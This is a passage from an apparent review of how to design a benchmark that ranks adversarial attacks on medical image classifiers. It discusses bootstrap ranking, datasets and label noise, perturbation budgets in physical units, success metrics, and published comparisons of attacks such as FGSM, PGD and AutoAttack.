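To show why the bootstrap is useful, Wiesenfarth and colleagues simulated two competitions, each with five programs and 50 test cases. Every program was clearly better than the next in the first competition, while all the results in the second came from the same distribution, so no program was truly better than another. A table of final places looks the same for both, but the bootstrap reveals the difference because the programs' ranks in the second competition keep changing from one resample to the next.

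They also applied the package to real results from 19 programs in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition with many separate tasks. In a task with many test cases, the winner came first or tied for first in every bootstrap sample. In a task with ten test cases, the interval for the fifth-place program ran from 4th to 13th. The researchers warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable with so few cases, since ten images may not represent the wider population well.

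AttackBench's score would complicate the bootstrap because the most resistant image sets ε₀, and about 37% of bootstrap samples leave that image out. In the four-image example with only A and B, leaving out image 4 lowers ε₀ from 5 to 2, which changes A's score from 0.73 to 1 and B's from 0.82 to 0. This reverses the ranking, as attack C did. A fixed range of ε avoids these jumps, so the bootstrap measures differences between attacks rather than changes in the scale.

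Resampling the images also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models. In ℓ∞, the difference in local score between APGD and targeted APGD ranges across the five models from 2.8 points in favour of APGD to 1.5 points against it. The average difference is 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the five models count as a random sample. Running both attacks on more images would not show which is stronger on models in general. The comparison with BIM is clearer, because APGD beat it on all five models. Even so, if two attacks were equally strong, one of them would win on all five about 6% of the time, so five models are barely enough to establish any order.

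### When to report a tie

A ranking should report a tie when the data don't support an order, either because a paired test finds no difference after correction for the number of comparisons or because the gap is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same attack. For example, APGD came out ahead of targeted APGD by 98.5 to 97.7 when Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on one image at a time instead of in batches. If two curves cross within the chosen range, the benchmark can still report which has the smaller area, but it should also state the budget at which they cross.

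In challengeR, tied methods share the better place, so two attacks tied at the top both rank first. Ties do not always divide attacks into separate groups, because A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly stronger than C. One solution is to rank each attack by the number of others it significantly beats. As Wiesenfarth and colleagues note, an attack can then rank above another without being significantly better than it, so the table of pairwise results should accompany the ranks. They also caution that a test may miss a real difference when there are too few cases, so a tie does not show that two attacks are equally strong.

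With enough images, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If A alone succeeds on 70 images out of 10,000 and B alone on 30, McNemar's test gives 16, well past the limit even for 190 comparisons, but the gap is only 0.4 percentage points. Maier-Hein and colleagues note that a statistically significant difference may not matter clinically, depending on the application. An organiser could set the smallest gap that counts, say one percentage point, before the attacks run.

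## Which images, models and definition of success should the benchmark use?

AttackBench uses everyday photographs and a definition of error suited to them. A CIFAR-10 picture shows one object, which the model either names correctly or doesn't. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, radiologists may disagree about them, and missing a collapsed lung usually does more harm than a false alarm. In a medical benchmark, the choices of images, models and error definition can each change which attack ranks first.

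### The candidate databases

Ghamizi and colleagues used three large collections of chest X-rays: ChestX-ray14 (the NIH set), CheXpert and PadChest. HAM10000 is a set of skin images that the ISIC skin-imaging group used in its 2018 challenge, and DeepDRiD is a smaller challenge set of retinal images. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) took images from many such sources, including ChestX-ray14, HAM10000 and DeepDRiD, shrank them to one small format, and fixed which images are for training, validation and testing.

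| Database | Images | Task | Source of labels | Original size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 14 findings, several per image | Software that reads reports | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| CheXpert | about 224,000 | 14 findings, several per image | Software that reads reports | Varies |
| PadChest | about 160,000 | Many findings per image | Reports, 27% annotated by physicians | Varies |
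| HAM10000 | 10,015 | One of 7 skin conditions | Biopsy, follow-up or experts | 600 × 450 |
| DeepDRiD | 1,600 | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | Eye specialists | 1,736 × 1,824 |
| MedMNIST v2 | 708,069 flat, 9,998 3D | 18 separate tasks | Mostly those of its sources | 28 × 28 after shrinking |

The collections also differ in their access terms. Yang and colleagues used only their own data or sources with Creative Commons licences, and got permission where a licence ruled out commercial use, so anyone can download their copies. Users of CheXpert and PadChest must accept research agreements before downloading the images. A benchmark using those two would probably have to send users to the original providers and rely on hashes, as AttackBench does.

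### Labels that radiologists dispute

The large X-ray sets could be made so large because software turns written reports into labels. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes how the CheXpert labeller marks each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. A blank means only that the report did not mention the condition, so the patient may still have it.

Radiologists who look at the images often disagree with these labels. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, inspected about 100 images from each class of ChestX-ray14 and found many classes ambiguous, partly because the original paper never explicitly defined them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had two radiologists check 120 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, another large X-ray set. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the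 labels. On about 20% of the images, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it.

Wrong labels affect an attack benchmark in two ways. If the model classifies a mislabelled image correctly, the smallest change needed is zero for every attack, so the image can't show which attack is stronger. If the model has learned the wrong label, an attack can "succeed" by pushing it to the right diagnosis.

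One remedy is to test only on images that several radiologists have read. For part of its data, *VisualCheXbert* used the majority vote of five radiologists who looked directly at the X-rays. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two radiologists with more than 15 years' experience reread 565 X-rays, partly to find a subset on which several readers agreed. This would be feasible for a benchmark that needs 1,000 images. But the benchmark would lose the borderline cases, where a wrong answer is least likely to raise suspicion.

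Another remedy is to ignore the labels and count any change in the model's answer. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) used the model's own predictions as labels to compute its gradient attacks. This lets every image contribute to the ranking, but an attack may then count as successful when it corrects the model's mistake. A benchmark could use this measure as a check on the main ranking.

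### One type of image or several

Apostolidis and Papakostas asked for "a common database". A single collection is simpler because one preparation procedure serves all the images. For chest X-rays, trained models are already available in a public library, TorchXRayVision, where Ghamizi and colleagues got theirs. But a ranking on chest X-rays may not hold for skin photographs. Even the robustness ranking of models under one attack changes between image types. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero attacked four small networks on seven MedMNIST sets in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), and no network was consistently the most robust.

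Several collections would therefore be better, with a separate ranking for each. An average over X-rays and skin photographs would have the same weakness as DeepSec's average over norms, because attackers don't choose image types at random. The earlier estimate of 320 million passes was for one set of 1,000 images. Four such sets, one per image type, would need up to 1.28 billion passes, or about 15 days on the same processor.

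MedMNIST's version of DeepDRiD, one of the collections in the table, is too small for ranking attacks on retinal images. It has 400 test images, and the best of the seven baseline methods that Yang and colleagues tried graded only 53.1% of them correctly. That leaves about 212 images on which an attack could turn a correct grade into an incorrect one.

### Small images or clinical resolution

MedMNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, so attacking them takes little compute, and their fixed format removes many of the differences in preparation that make results hard to compare between papers. But images this small lose much of their medical content. If a chest X-ray covers 40 centimetres, each pixel is about 1.4 centimetres wide, larger than many lung nodules. Yang and colleagues merged or dropped some classes because small images made the original tasks too hard, and they warn that the data are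 not intended for clinical use.

Their baselines can't show whether more detailed images improve accuracy, because the 224-pixel images were enlarged from the 28-pixel versions and held no new detail. ResNet-18 averaged 81.9% accuracy on the twelve 2D data sets with the 28-pixel images and 82.1% with the enlarged ones. The collection now also comes in 64-, 128- and 224-pixel versions (*Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data*, 2025).

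Resolution also affects how much an attacker can change within a given budget. Changing every pixel of a greyscale image by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.11 at 28×28, 0.88 at 224×224 and 4.0 at 1,024×1,024, so an ℓ2 budget chosen for one image size is a poor guide for another. An ℓ∞ budget sets the same limit on each pixel at any resolution, but a larger image gives the attacker far more pixels to change.

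The computation a convolutional network needs grows roughly with the number of pixels, so a full-size chest X-ray takes about 21 times as much as a 224-pixel one. An organiser could screen out faulty attack code on 28-pixel images, rank the remaining attacks at 224 pixels, and rerun the best few at clinical resolution on one or two models. If the order changes at clinical resolution, the 224-pixel ranking should not be applied to hospital systems.

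### Patients, splits and hidden images

Test images must come from patients whom the model has never seen. ChestX-ray14 has between three and four images per patient on average, so a random split by image would put the same lungs in both training and test sets. Yang and colleagues kept the official splits where these existed and otherwise describe splitting by patient. Two of their sets still look doubtful:

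- *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found duplicates in DermaMNIST, the shrunken HAM10000, that leak from its training images into its test images. The study supplies a corrected version, DermaMNIST-C.
- TissueMNIST contains 236,386 kidney cells from only three tissue specimens. With a split of 7:1:2, training and test cells almost certainly share specimens.

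Leakage inflates clean accuracy, though it doesn't obviously favour one attack over another. A model may also make unusually confident predictions on images it has practically memorised, so the smallest changes needed to alter those predictions may not apply to new patients' images.

The number of patients also limits how precise a ranking can be. OrganAMNIST has 17,778 test images, but they come from just 70 CT scans. Slices of one scan resemble each other, so a standard error that treats them as independent is too small. The bootstrap should draw patients with all their images, not single images. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) similarly used a score per patient as their main outcome in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They cut each tissue slide into tiles, classified 100 tiles and averaged the results.

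A hidden test set matters less for attacks than for classifiers, because an attack computes a new change for each image and so can't memorise the test set. But its developer can try many settings on public test images and keep the ones that score best. To prevent this, the organisers could hold back some images and run the submitted code on those images themselves. The images would ideally come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the public collections, since models may have been pretrained on any public image. The kidney and stomach cancer slides on which Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested their models came from such hospitals, in Aachen and Bern, and are available only on request.

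### What ε means in physical units

A CT scanner measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays and expresses this in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Scans usually cover about 4,096 units. Before classification, software often selects a narrower range, called a window, and maps it to the 256 grey levels of an 8-bit image. The same ε then stands for very different physical changes:

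| Budget | 400-unit window | Full 4,096-unit range |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.6 HU | 16 HU |
| 4/255 | 6.3 HU | 64 HU |
| 8/255 | 12.5 HU | 129 HU |

In the experiment by Balli and colleagues, for example, the model searches CT scans of a plastic test object for small cylinders that differ from the background by 45 or 55 HU. With a 400 HU window, a budget (ε) of 8/255 is less than a third of that contrast. With the full range, it is more than twice that contrast, so an attacker could erase or draw a cylinder, and the model's changed answer would correctly describe the altered image. Balli and colleagues set ε on the normalised image, so converting it to HU requires knowing the range they normalised. Yang and colleagues applied an "abdominal window" to their CT organ sets without giving its width, so the physical size of 1/255 is unknown there too.

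Chest X-rays and photographs have no comparable scale, so a benchmark can state ε as a share of the range of values in the stored file. One grey level of an 8-bit image corresponds to 16 levels of a 12-bit original, so an attacker with access to the original can make much finer changes.

The clearest way to fix the meaning of ε is to treat all preprocessing as part of the attacked system:

1. The attack changes pixel values in the stored file, with ε in that file's own units.
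2. The windowing, cropping, resizing and scaling run inside the model's wrapper, and gradients pass back through them.
3. The attack rounds its result to whole values, as a real file requires.
4. The benchmark runs the rounded file through the whole system and checks that it still causes the error.

An attack applied after preprocessing alters an image that the hospital never stores. When software shrinks an X-ray from 1,024 to 224 pixels on a side, each new pixel corresponds to about 21 original ones, so an attacker who can edit only the original has to find a change that survives the shrinking. Windowing also erases some changes. Air lies far below an abdominal window, so it appears black even if the attacker has shifted it by 10 HU. MedMNIST images have already gone through these steps, so researchers can use them to rank attacks on classifiers but not to show what an attacker could do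 to a scan in a hospital archive.

### The model zoo

The models must first be able to do the task. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on seven networks and four sets of medical images, but the networks had been trained only on ImageNet photographs. Such a network would probably misclassify most skin lesions before any attack, and the paper counts every wrong answer as a successful attack. This would explain why the success rate of transfer attacks on the convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% while the attack budget grew sixteenfold. A benchmark should publish each model's results on unaltered images and reject models that fall well short of known baselines, such as the 91% that Yang and colleagues reached on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images.

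The models also have to leave room for attacks to differ. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained the same network with and without adversarial training on five MedMNIST sets, then ran AutoAttack with ε = 4/255. The undefended models kept at most 0.04% accuracy. Several other attacks would probably reach nearly the same floor, and a table of results at that budget would show them tied. The adversarially trained models did much better. These are their balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the accuracies for each class:

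| Data set | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 76.08% | 57.45% | 18.63 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.68% | 73.85% | 9.83 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.60% | 59.00% | 13.60 |
| OrganSMNIST (CT) | 73.71% | 67.88% | 5.83 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75% | 64.79% | 9.96 |

An attack that achieves nothing leaves accuracy unchanged, so results for attacks weaker than AutoAttack fall between the clean accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack. On the CT images, that range is less than six points, so an organiser would need a larger perturbation budget to tell attacks apart there.

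Differences in attack strength can be hard to detect on undefended models, as the results of Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero show. On retinal scans, their four networks scored between 0.012 and 0.041 under FGSM, and between 0.008 and 0.040 under ten-step PGD. (The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all classes equally.) Each network's two scores differed by at most 0.006, about as much as results varied between training runs. The scores were too close to zero to tell whether the two attacks are almost equally strong. The networks had also been trained on only 50 images per class and scored no higher than 0.304 before the attack.

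Ranking attacks by the smallest successful change, as AttackBench does, solves part of the problem, because two attacks that both reduce accuracy to zero at 4/255 can still differ in how small a change they need. Against a fragile model, though, those differences may be smaller than one grey level, which an 8-bit file can't record. In AttackBench too, the strong attacks' results barely differed against the undefended model.

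The benchmark should still include undefended models, since nine of the 16 chest X-ray studies in Ghamizi and colleagues' review attacked only those. A reasonable set of eight models would include an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each of four networks: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 both pretrained on medical images, and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on ImageNet. Comparing the two ResNet-50 networks would isolate the effect of the pretraining data, and comparing the two versions of each network would isolate the effect of adversarial training. The benchmark should report results for undefended and adversarially trained models separately.

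Adversarial training may bias the ranking. Mouton and colleagues trained their robust models on images from ten-step PGD, so these models may resist PGD better than other kinds of attack. Including one defended model trained without PGD images would help reveal such a bias.

The benchmark could later include systems that answer questions about a medical image in words. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports the same kind of contrast for these systems. Under PGD, accuracy fell to about 25–26% for models with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 91.47% to 84.45% for an adversarially fine-tuned model.

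### What counts as a wrong diagnosis

For a task with one label per image, such as naming a skin lesion, the simplest definition of success is that the attack changes the model's top answer from right to wrong. This definition treats all errors as equal unless the benchmark also records their size. In a retinal dataset with five grades of severity, for example, changing the answer from the highest grade to the next one down would count the same as changing it to "no disease".

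Accuracy can be misleading when each image is labelled for several findings. In the baseline tests by Yang and colleagues, ResNet-18 was 94.7% accurate on the shrunken ChestX-ray14, but its AUC was only 0.768. Most of the 14 findings are absent from most X-rays, so a model gets high accuracy by usually answering "absent". An attack that hid every disease would barely change its accuracy.

AUC avoids this problem, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two diseased images score 0.75 and 0.70, two healthy ones score 0.40 and 0.35, and the hospital treats anything above 0.5 as positive. The AUC is 1. If an attack lowers all four scores by 0.30, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the model now misses both diseased images. AUC also describes a whole set of images, so it can't measure the smallest successful change for each one.

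The most practical way to define success is to fix a clinical threshold before the attack and count the images that the attack moves across it. A miss is a diseased image that the model flagged before the attack but not after. A false alarm is a healthy image that the model flagged only after the attack. A benchmark should report a separate success rate for each, since Finlayson's insurer would want misses and the dermatologist would want false alarms.

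The choice of threshold affects whether a miss or a false alarm is easier to cause. For example, a diseased image with a score of 0.90 and a healthy one with a score of 0.05 have logits of 2.2 and −2.9. If the threshold is 0.5, which is a logit of 0, the attacker has to shift the diseased image's logit by 2.2 to cause a miss and the healthy image's by 2.9 to cause a false alarm, so a miss is easier. A screening programme might set the threshold at 0.2, a logit of −1.4, to catch nearly every case. The shifts then become 3.6 and 1.6, so a false alarm is easier. A benchmark should therefore publish its thresholds and the shares of diseased and healthy images that each model classifies correctly before the attack.

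*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a different measure, which is the share of random changes, such as blur or altered brightness, that leave the answer correct. That suits a hospital worried about faulty equipment. We can learn little about attackers from it, because they choose their changes, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of attacks.

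### k-robust accuracy and RISK

Ghamizi and colleagues designed two measures for X-rays with several findings. The first, k-robust accuracy, compares the k findings that the model scores highest with the top k in the correct labels:

acc_k(x, y) = |top_k(y) ∩ top_k(M(x))| / k

Here x is the attacked image, y its correct labels and M(x) the model's scores. Suppose an X-ray shows atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion, and the model ranks infiltration, nodule and effusion highest under attack. Two of the three match, so the image scores 2/3 for k = 3. The benchmark averages these scores over all images.

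The choice of k changes which model looks most robust. These are the results for white-box PGD at ε = 1/255 on NIH images:

| Model trained on | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 21.41% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 6.28% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 21.16% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.78% | 32.12% |

The NIH-trained model ranks first for k = 1 but fourth for k = 3, where the PadChest-trained model leads. The ranking changes even more in the averages over attacks computed on each of the six models. In those averages, the model trained on three collections moves from fifth for k = 1 (2.8%) to first for k = 3 (35.6%), just ahead of the PadChest-trained model (35.2%).

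Scores rise from k = 1 to k = 3 partly because a larger k makes a match by chance more likely. A model that ranked the 18 findings at random would score 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3, so the NIH-trained model's 21.41% is not far above chance.

The formula also doesn't fully define the "top three" correct labels for images with fewer than three diseases. The correct labels are only zeros and ones, and the NIH images that Ghamizi and colleagues describe have one, two or three diseases each. For an image with one disease, the top three must include two absent findings, with no rule for choosing them, so even a perfect model could score below 100%. The benchmark could instead measure what share of the diseases present remain among the model's top k, with k at least as large as the number of diseases.

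The second measure, RISK, is meant to show how implausible the attacked answer is. Ghamizi and colleagues count how often each pair of findings occurs together in the NIH data, then invert and normalise the counts to get a matrix C with high values for rare pairs. If y* is the finding that the model ranks first on the clean image and x* is the attacked image, then

RISK = Σⱼ M(x*)ⱼ · C(y*)ⱼ

which adds up the scores of all findings j after the attack, each multiplied by how rarely it occurs with y*. A lower value means a more robust model. In the NIH data, infiltration often occurs with atelectasis but seldom with pneumothorax. As an invented example, let the weights for infiltration be 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.9 for pneumothorax, and ignore the other findings. An attack that makes the model score them 0.8 and 0.1 gives a RISK of 0.17, while scores of 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.73.

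In the targeted tests, the NIH-trained model had the lowest RISK, at 0.17 to 0.18 depending on the attack's loss function, and the PadChest-trained model had the highest, at 0.27 to 0.28. The model that ranked first for k = 3 in the untargeted tests therefore ranked last here.

Rarity is a poor measure of harm, however, because two diseases that seldom occur together may still need the same treatment, and two that often do may need different ones. RISK is also measured from the model's original prediction, which may have been wrong. A model that gives everything a low score gets a low RISK even if it misses the disease. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest judging errors by how similar the treatments are. A table in which clinicians rate the harm of mistaking each disease for another, set before the test, would do that more directly.

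### Outlines and positions

An attack on a model that outlines tumours or organs can do anything from shaving off a few pixels to removing the outline altogether, so the benchmark needs a threshold for success. It could adapt the method of Balli and colleagues, whose model marks the positions of cylinders. They scored the distance between the model's mark and a human observer's, using thresholds based on how much human observers' marks vary. For segmentation, the benchmark could count an attack as successful when the overlap with the correct outline, measured by the Dice coefficient, falls below the overlap that two radiologists typically reach with each other. It could then record the smallest change to the image that crosses this threshold and calculate the same curves and areas as for classifiers.

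Segmentation results should stay in a separate table. Balli and colleagues scored their model's two tasks separately. Their fast gradient attack changed up to 75% of the model's detection answers at intermediate budgets but succeeded on only 42% of positions at moderate budgets.

### Can a clinician see the change?

Researchers usually describe adversarial changes as invisible, but few have tested this on clinicians. In a very small test, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used PGD to attack three tiles from kidney cancer slides, each at 50 strengths (ε) between 0 and 0.5. One doctor, who did not know the strengths, sorted the attacked tiles into "noise detectable" and "no noise detectable". The researchers fitted a curve to these answers and estimated a detection threshold of ε = 0.19 for attacks on a ResNet and 0.13 for attacks on a vision transformer.

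On the 0–1 scale these thresholds would equal 48 and 33 grey levels out of 255, which is surprisingly high. Curl and colleagues call a budget of 32/255 "clearly visible", although they didn't test it on anyone. The busy texture of stained tissue may hide noise that would stand out on a smooth X-ray. If ε applied to values the software had already normalised, the real changes may also have been smaller. The experiment used only one observer and three tiles, so it can't set a limit for other hospitals or image types. Still, the gap between the two thresholds suggests that equal ℓ∞ budgets are not equally visible, since noise computed for one network was easier to see than noise computed for the other.

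Many papers use similarity indices instead of observers. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic measure of the average squared change. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small neighbourhoods in the original and altered images and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Curl and colleagues measured both indices and the ℓ2 size of the change. The rank correlation with ℓ2 size was −1.00 for PSNR, which follows from the definition of PSNR, and −0.975 for SSIM. For the attacks they tested, the indices therefore gave almost no information beyond the ℓ2 size. They also report that none of the three measures was related to attack success, but this result means little because the models they used had never learned the medical tasks.

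Because SSIM is an average, it can miss a small change that matters. If an attacker erases a 10-by-10-pixel spot from a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray, more than 99% of the neighbourhoods stay the same and SSIM remains at about 0.99, even if the spot was the tumour.

A better test would show several radiologists pairs of images, one original and one altered, and ask which is which. If they chose correctly about half the time, the change would be invisible under those conditions. The radiologists should be free to adjust the display as they do at work, because a change of 12.5 HU is 3% of the brightness range in a 400-unit window but 16% in an 80-unit window, which radiologists use for the brain. The radiologists should also say whether the altered image still shows the same disease, because a change that alters the true diagnosis is no longer an adversarial attack.

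## What have side-by-side comparisons on medical images found?

Since 2018, several teams have run different attacks on the same medical images and the same models. This removes two of the largest confounders, but no team also did both of the following: limit every attack to the same number of passes, and publish the smallest change that worked on each image. As of October 2026, no public leaderboard appears to rank attacks on medical images, so these studies are the closest to the comparison that Apostolidis and Papakostas proposed. Those from 2018 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. Studies from 2025 and 2026 add newer networks, more variants of PGD and parts of AutoAttack, but in those that report step counts, the iterative attacks still take only 10 or 20 steps.

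### Ten attacks on chest X-rays (2018)

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) tried ten attacks on two large convolutional networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large. They trained both on ChestX-ray14 to separate X-rays with any disease from X-rays with none. They also built a second version of each network with a different kind of pooling, the step that replaces neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Of the 200 test images, 107 had no finding, so always predicting "no finding" would have been 53.5% accurate. The four models were 70–73% accurate before the attacks.

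| Attack | Accuracy left, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, BIM, L-BFGS (an early optimisation attack) | 0% |
| DeepFool | 0–1% |
| Gaussian blur | 3–6% |
| Contrast reduction | 10–41% |
| Gaussian noise | 14–48% |
| Local search for sensitive pixels | 32–72% |
| Single pixel | 70–73% (no effect) |

These results rank the five gradient attacks above most of the others, but not against each other. The software enlarged each change until the model's answer flipped, with no stated upper limit, so 0% means only that some size of change worked on every image. Even FGSM should reach 0% under those conditions. Ranking the five would require the size of the smallest successful change for each image. The search must have produced those numbers, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues published only how often the attacks succeeded.

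The missing sizes matter most for blur. The paper describes the blur, contrast and noise attacks as almost unsuccessful, but its table shows that blur cut accuracy to 6% or less. Blur was easy to see, which counted against it, while the changes from the gradient attacks were hard to see. The researchers judged visibility themselves and reported no formal test with radiologists.

The ranking of the weaker attacks depended on the pooling method. On Inception-ResNet-v2 with maximum pooling, accuracy was 10% under contrast reduction and 32% under noise. With average pooling, it was 24% under contrast reduction and 14% under noise. On NASNet-Large, noise was the stronger attack with maximum pooling, and contrast reduction was stronger with average pooling.

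### Four attacks on three types of image (2019)

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, set a fixed budget instead. They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and skin photographs, each with two classes, and on versions of the X-ray task with three and four classes. They then ran white-box, untargeted FGSM, BIM, PGD and an ℓ∞ version of C&W. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021. These are the accuracies in percent:

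| Attack | Retina, ε = 1/255 | X-ray, ε = 1/255 | Skin, ε = 1/255 | X-ray, 2 classes, ε = 0.3/255 | X-ray, 3 classes, ε = 0.3/255 | X-ray, 4 classes, ε = 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03 | 93.99 | 87.62 | 93.99 | 90.01 | 84.26 |
| FGSM | 1.15 | 1.90 | 29.98 | 16.26 | 10.07 | 3.01 |
| BIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
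| C&W | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 1.84 | 0.17 |

FGSM is last in every column, and at 1/255 the three iterative attacks leave less than 1% everywhere. The differences among those three are tiny at that budget. On skin, 0.21% and 0.43% match one and two images out of 467, the number that the model read correctly before the attack. (The percentages under attack therefore seem to leave out images that the model misread from the start.)

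At 0.3/255 the three attacks differ slightly, and their ranking changes with the task. C&W ranks first with two classes, last with three, and second with four. Its two-class lead over PGD is about five images out of nearly 8,000, so it could easily be chance. The three-class gap is much less likely to be chance, since C&W failed on roughly 165 images and PGD on 27.

With two classes, there is in fact hardly any difference between these versions of PGD and C&W. Ma and colleagues ran C&W as PGD with another loss, which lowers the margin m between the logit of the correct class and that of the wrong one. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss that PGD raises is

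J = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

which depends on the image only through m and always rises as m falls. The two gradients therefore differ only by a positive factor, and both attacks keep nothing but the sign. From the same starting point, they move every pixel in the same direction at every step. Only the start, C&W's stopping rule and rounding errors can make the results differ. With three or more classes, cross-entropy depends on all the logits and C&W's loss on just two, so the attacks can take different paths. A benchmark made up of two-class tasks could not rank these two losses however many images it had.

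The attack settings probably explain PGD's lead over BIM at 0.3/255. BIM took 40 steps of ε/40, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction. PGD started from a random point and took 20 steps of ε/10, enough to cross the budget from one edge to the other. These runs don't show whether the random start or the longer steps helped. In AttackBench's ℓ∞ results on everyday photographs, BIM scored slightly above PGD.

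The study's software scaled pixels to between −1 and 1, so a change of 1/255 may be only half a grey level. The X-ray classifier was also poorer than its 94% accuracy suggests, because its AUC was only 61%. Together, these figures probably mean that nearly all the X-rays showed no finding and the model usually gave that answer.

How the number of classes affects robustness is disputed, and the FGSM results are more informative on this than the PGD results that later papers discussed. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 16% to 10% to 3% as the number of classes rose from two to three to four, which supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion that more classes make a model easier to attack. Their evidence that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs is weaker. They compared untargeted attacks on medical images, which needed perturbations of less than 1/255, with targeted attacks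 on photographs, which often need more than 8/255. But targeted attacks on models with many classes are harder whether or not the images are medical.

### A first place that didn't hold (2020)

Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, compared five ℓ∞ attacks on models that score six labels in CheXpert X-rays. Besides FGSM and PGD, they ran three variants:

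- MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones.
- DII-FGSM randomly resizes the image before computing some of the gradients.
- DAA (distributionally adversarial attack) adds to each image's gradient a weighted sum of the gradients of other images in the same batch.

The table gives the average AUC in the white-box tests:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
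|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.827 |
| FGSM | 0.298 | 0.300 | 0.338 | 0.201 |
| PGD | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.093 | 0.045 |
| DII-FGSM | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.092 | 0.052 |
| DAA | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.040 |

DAA has the lowest AUC on all four networks, although it beats PGD by only 0.0004 on DenseNet-121. FGSM has the highest AUC on all four by a wide margin. PGD beats MI-FGSM on two networks and loses to it on the other two.

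On a DenseNet-121 hardened by adversarial training, DAA dropped from first to fourth. It left the model with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.804 to 0.808 for MI-FGSM, PGD and DII-FGSM. The model had trained on PGD images, which should if anything have made PGD look weaker. The perturbation budget probably changed too, so the new ranking could come from the model, the budget or both. The main comparison used ε = 0.3, but adversarial training used 4/255 (0.016), and AUCs above 0.8 suggest that the hardened model was tested at about that smaller budget.

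The paper gives no pixel scale for ε = 0.3. On the 0–1 scale it is 76 grey levels, far more than any attacker would need. When Rao and colleagues varied ε with 40 steps, the AUC began to rise again beyond 0.25 under DII-FGSM and at 0.3 under PGD and DAA. They concluded that excessive changes weaken an attack. But a perfect search would never do worse with a larger ε, so it is more likely that these attacks searched poorly. The main table therefore probably uses an ε at which some of them had already started to fail.

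### Six attacks on tissue slides (2022)

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues took a much smaller budget and a wider choice of attacks. Their models sorted tiles from kidney cancer slides into three subtypes, and every attack ran on the same 450 tiles. The models were a ResNet-50, a larger relative of it called BiT that had pretrained on more images, and a vision transformer (ViT). The success rates of five of the attacks, in percent, were:

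| Attack | ResNet, ε = 0.0015 | BiT, ε = 0.0015 | ViT, ε = 0.0015 | ResNet, ε = 0.1 | BiT, ε = 0.1 | ViT, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.00 | 46.00 | 12.89 | 64.22 | 62.00 | 55.11 |
| PGD | 50.22 | 45.56 | 14.44 | 64.00 | 63.33 | 60.89 |
| FAB | 44.44 | 56.44 | 12.00 | 52.00 | 58.00 | 55.11 |
| Square Attack | 24.00 | 15.78 | 3.11 | 54.89 | 58.00 | 55.78 |
| AutoAttack | 48.67 | 56.89 | 13.33 | 54.89 | 58.00 | 55.78 |

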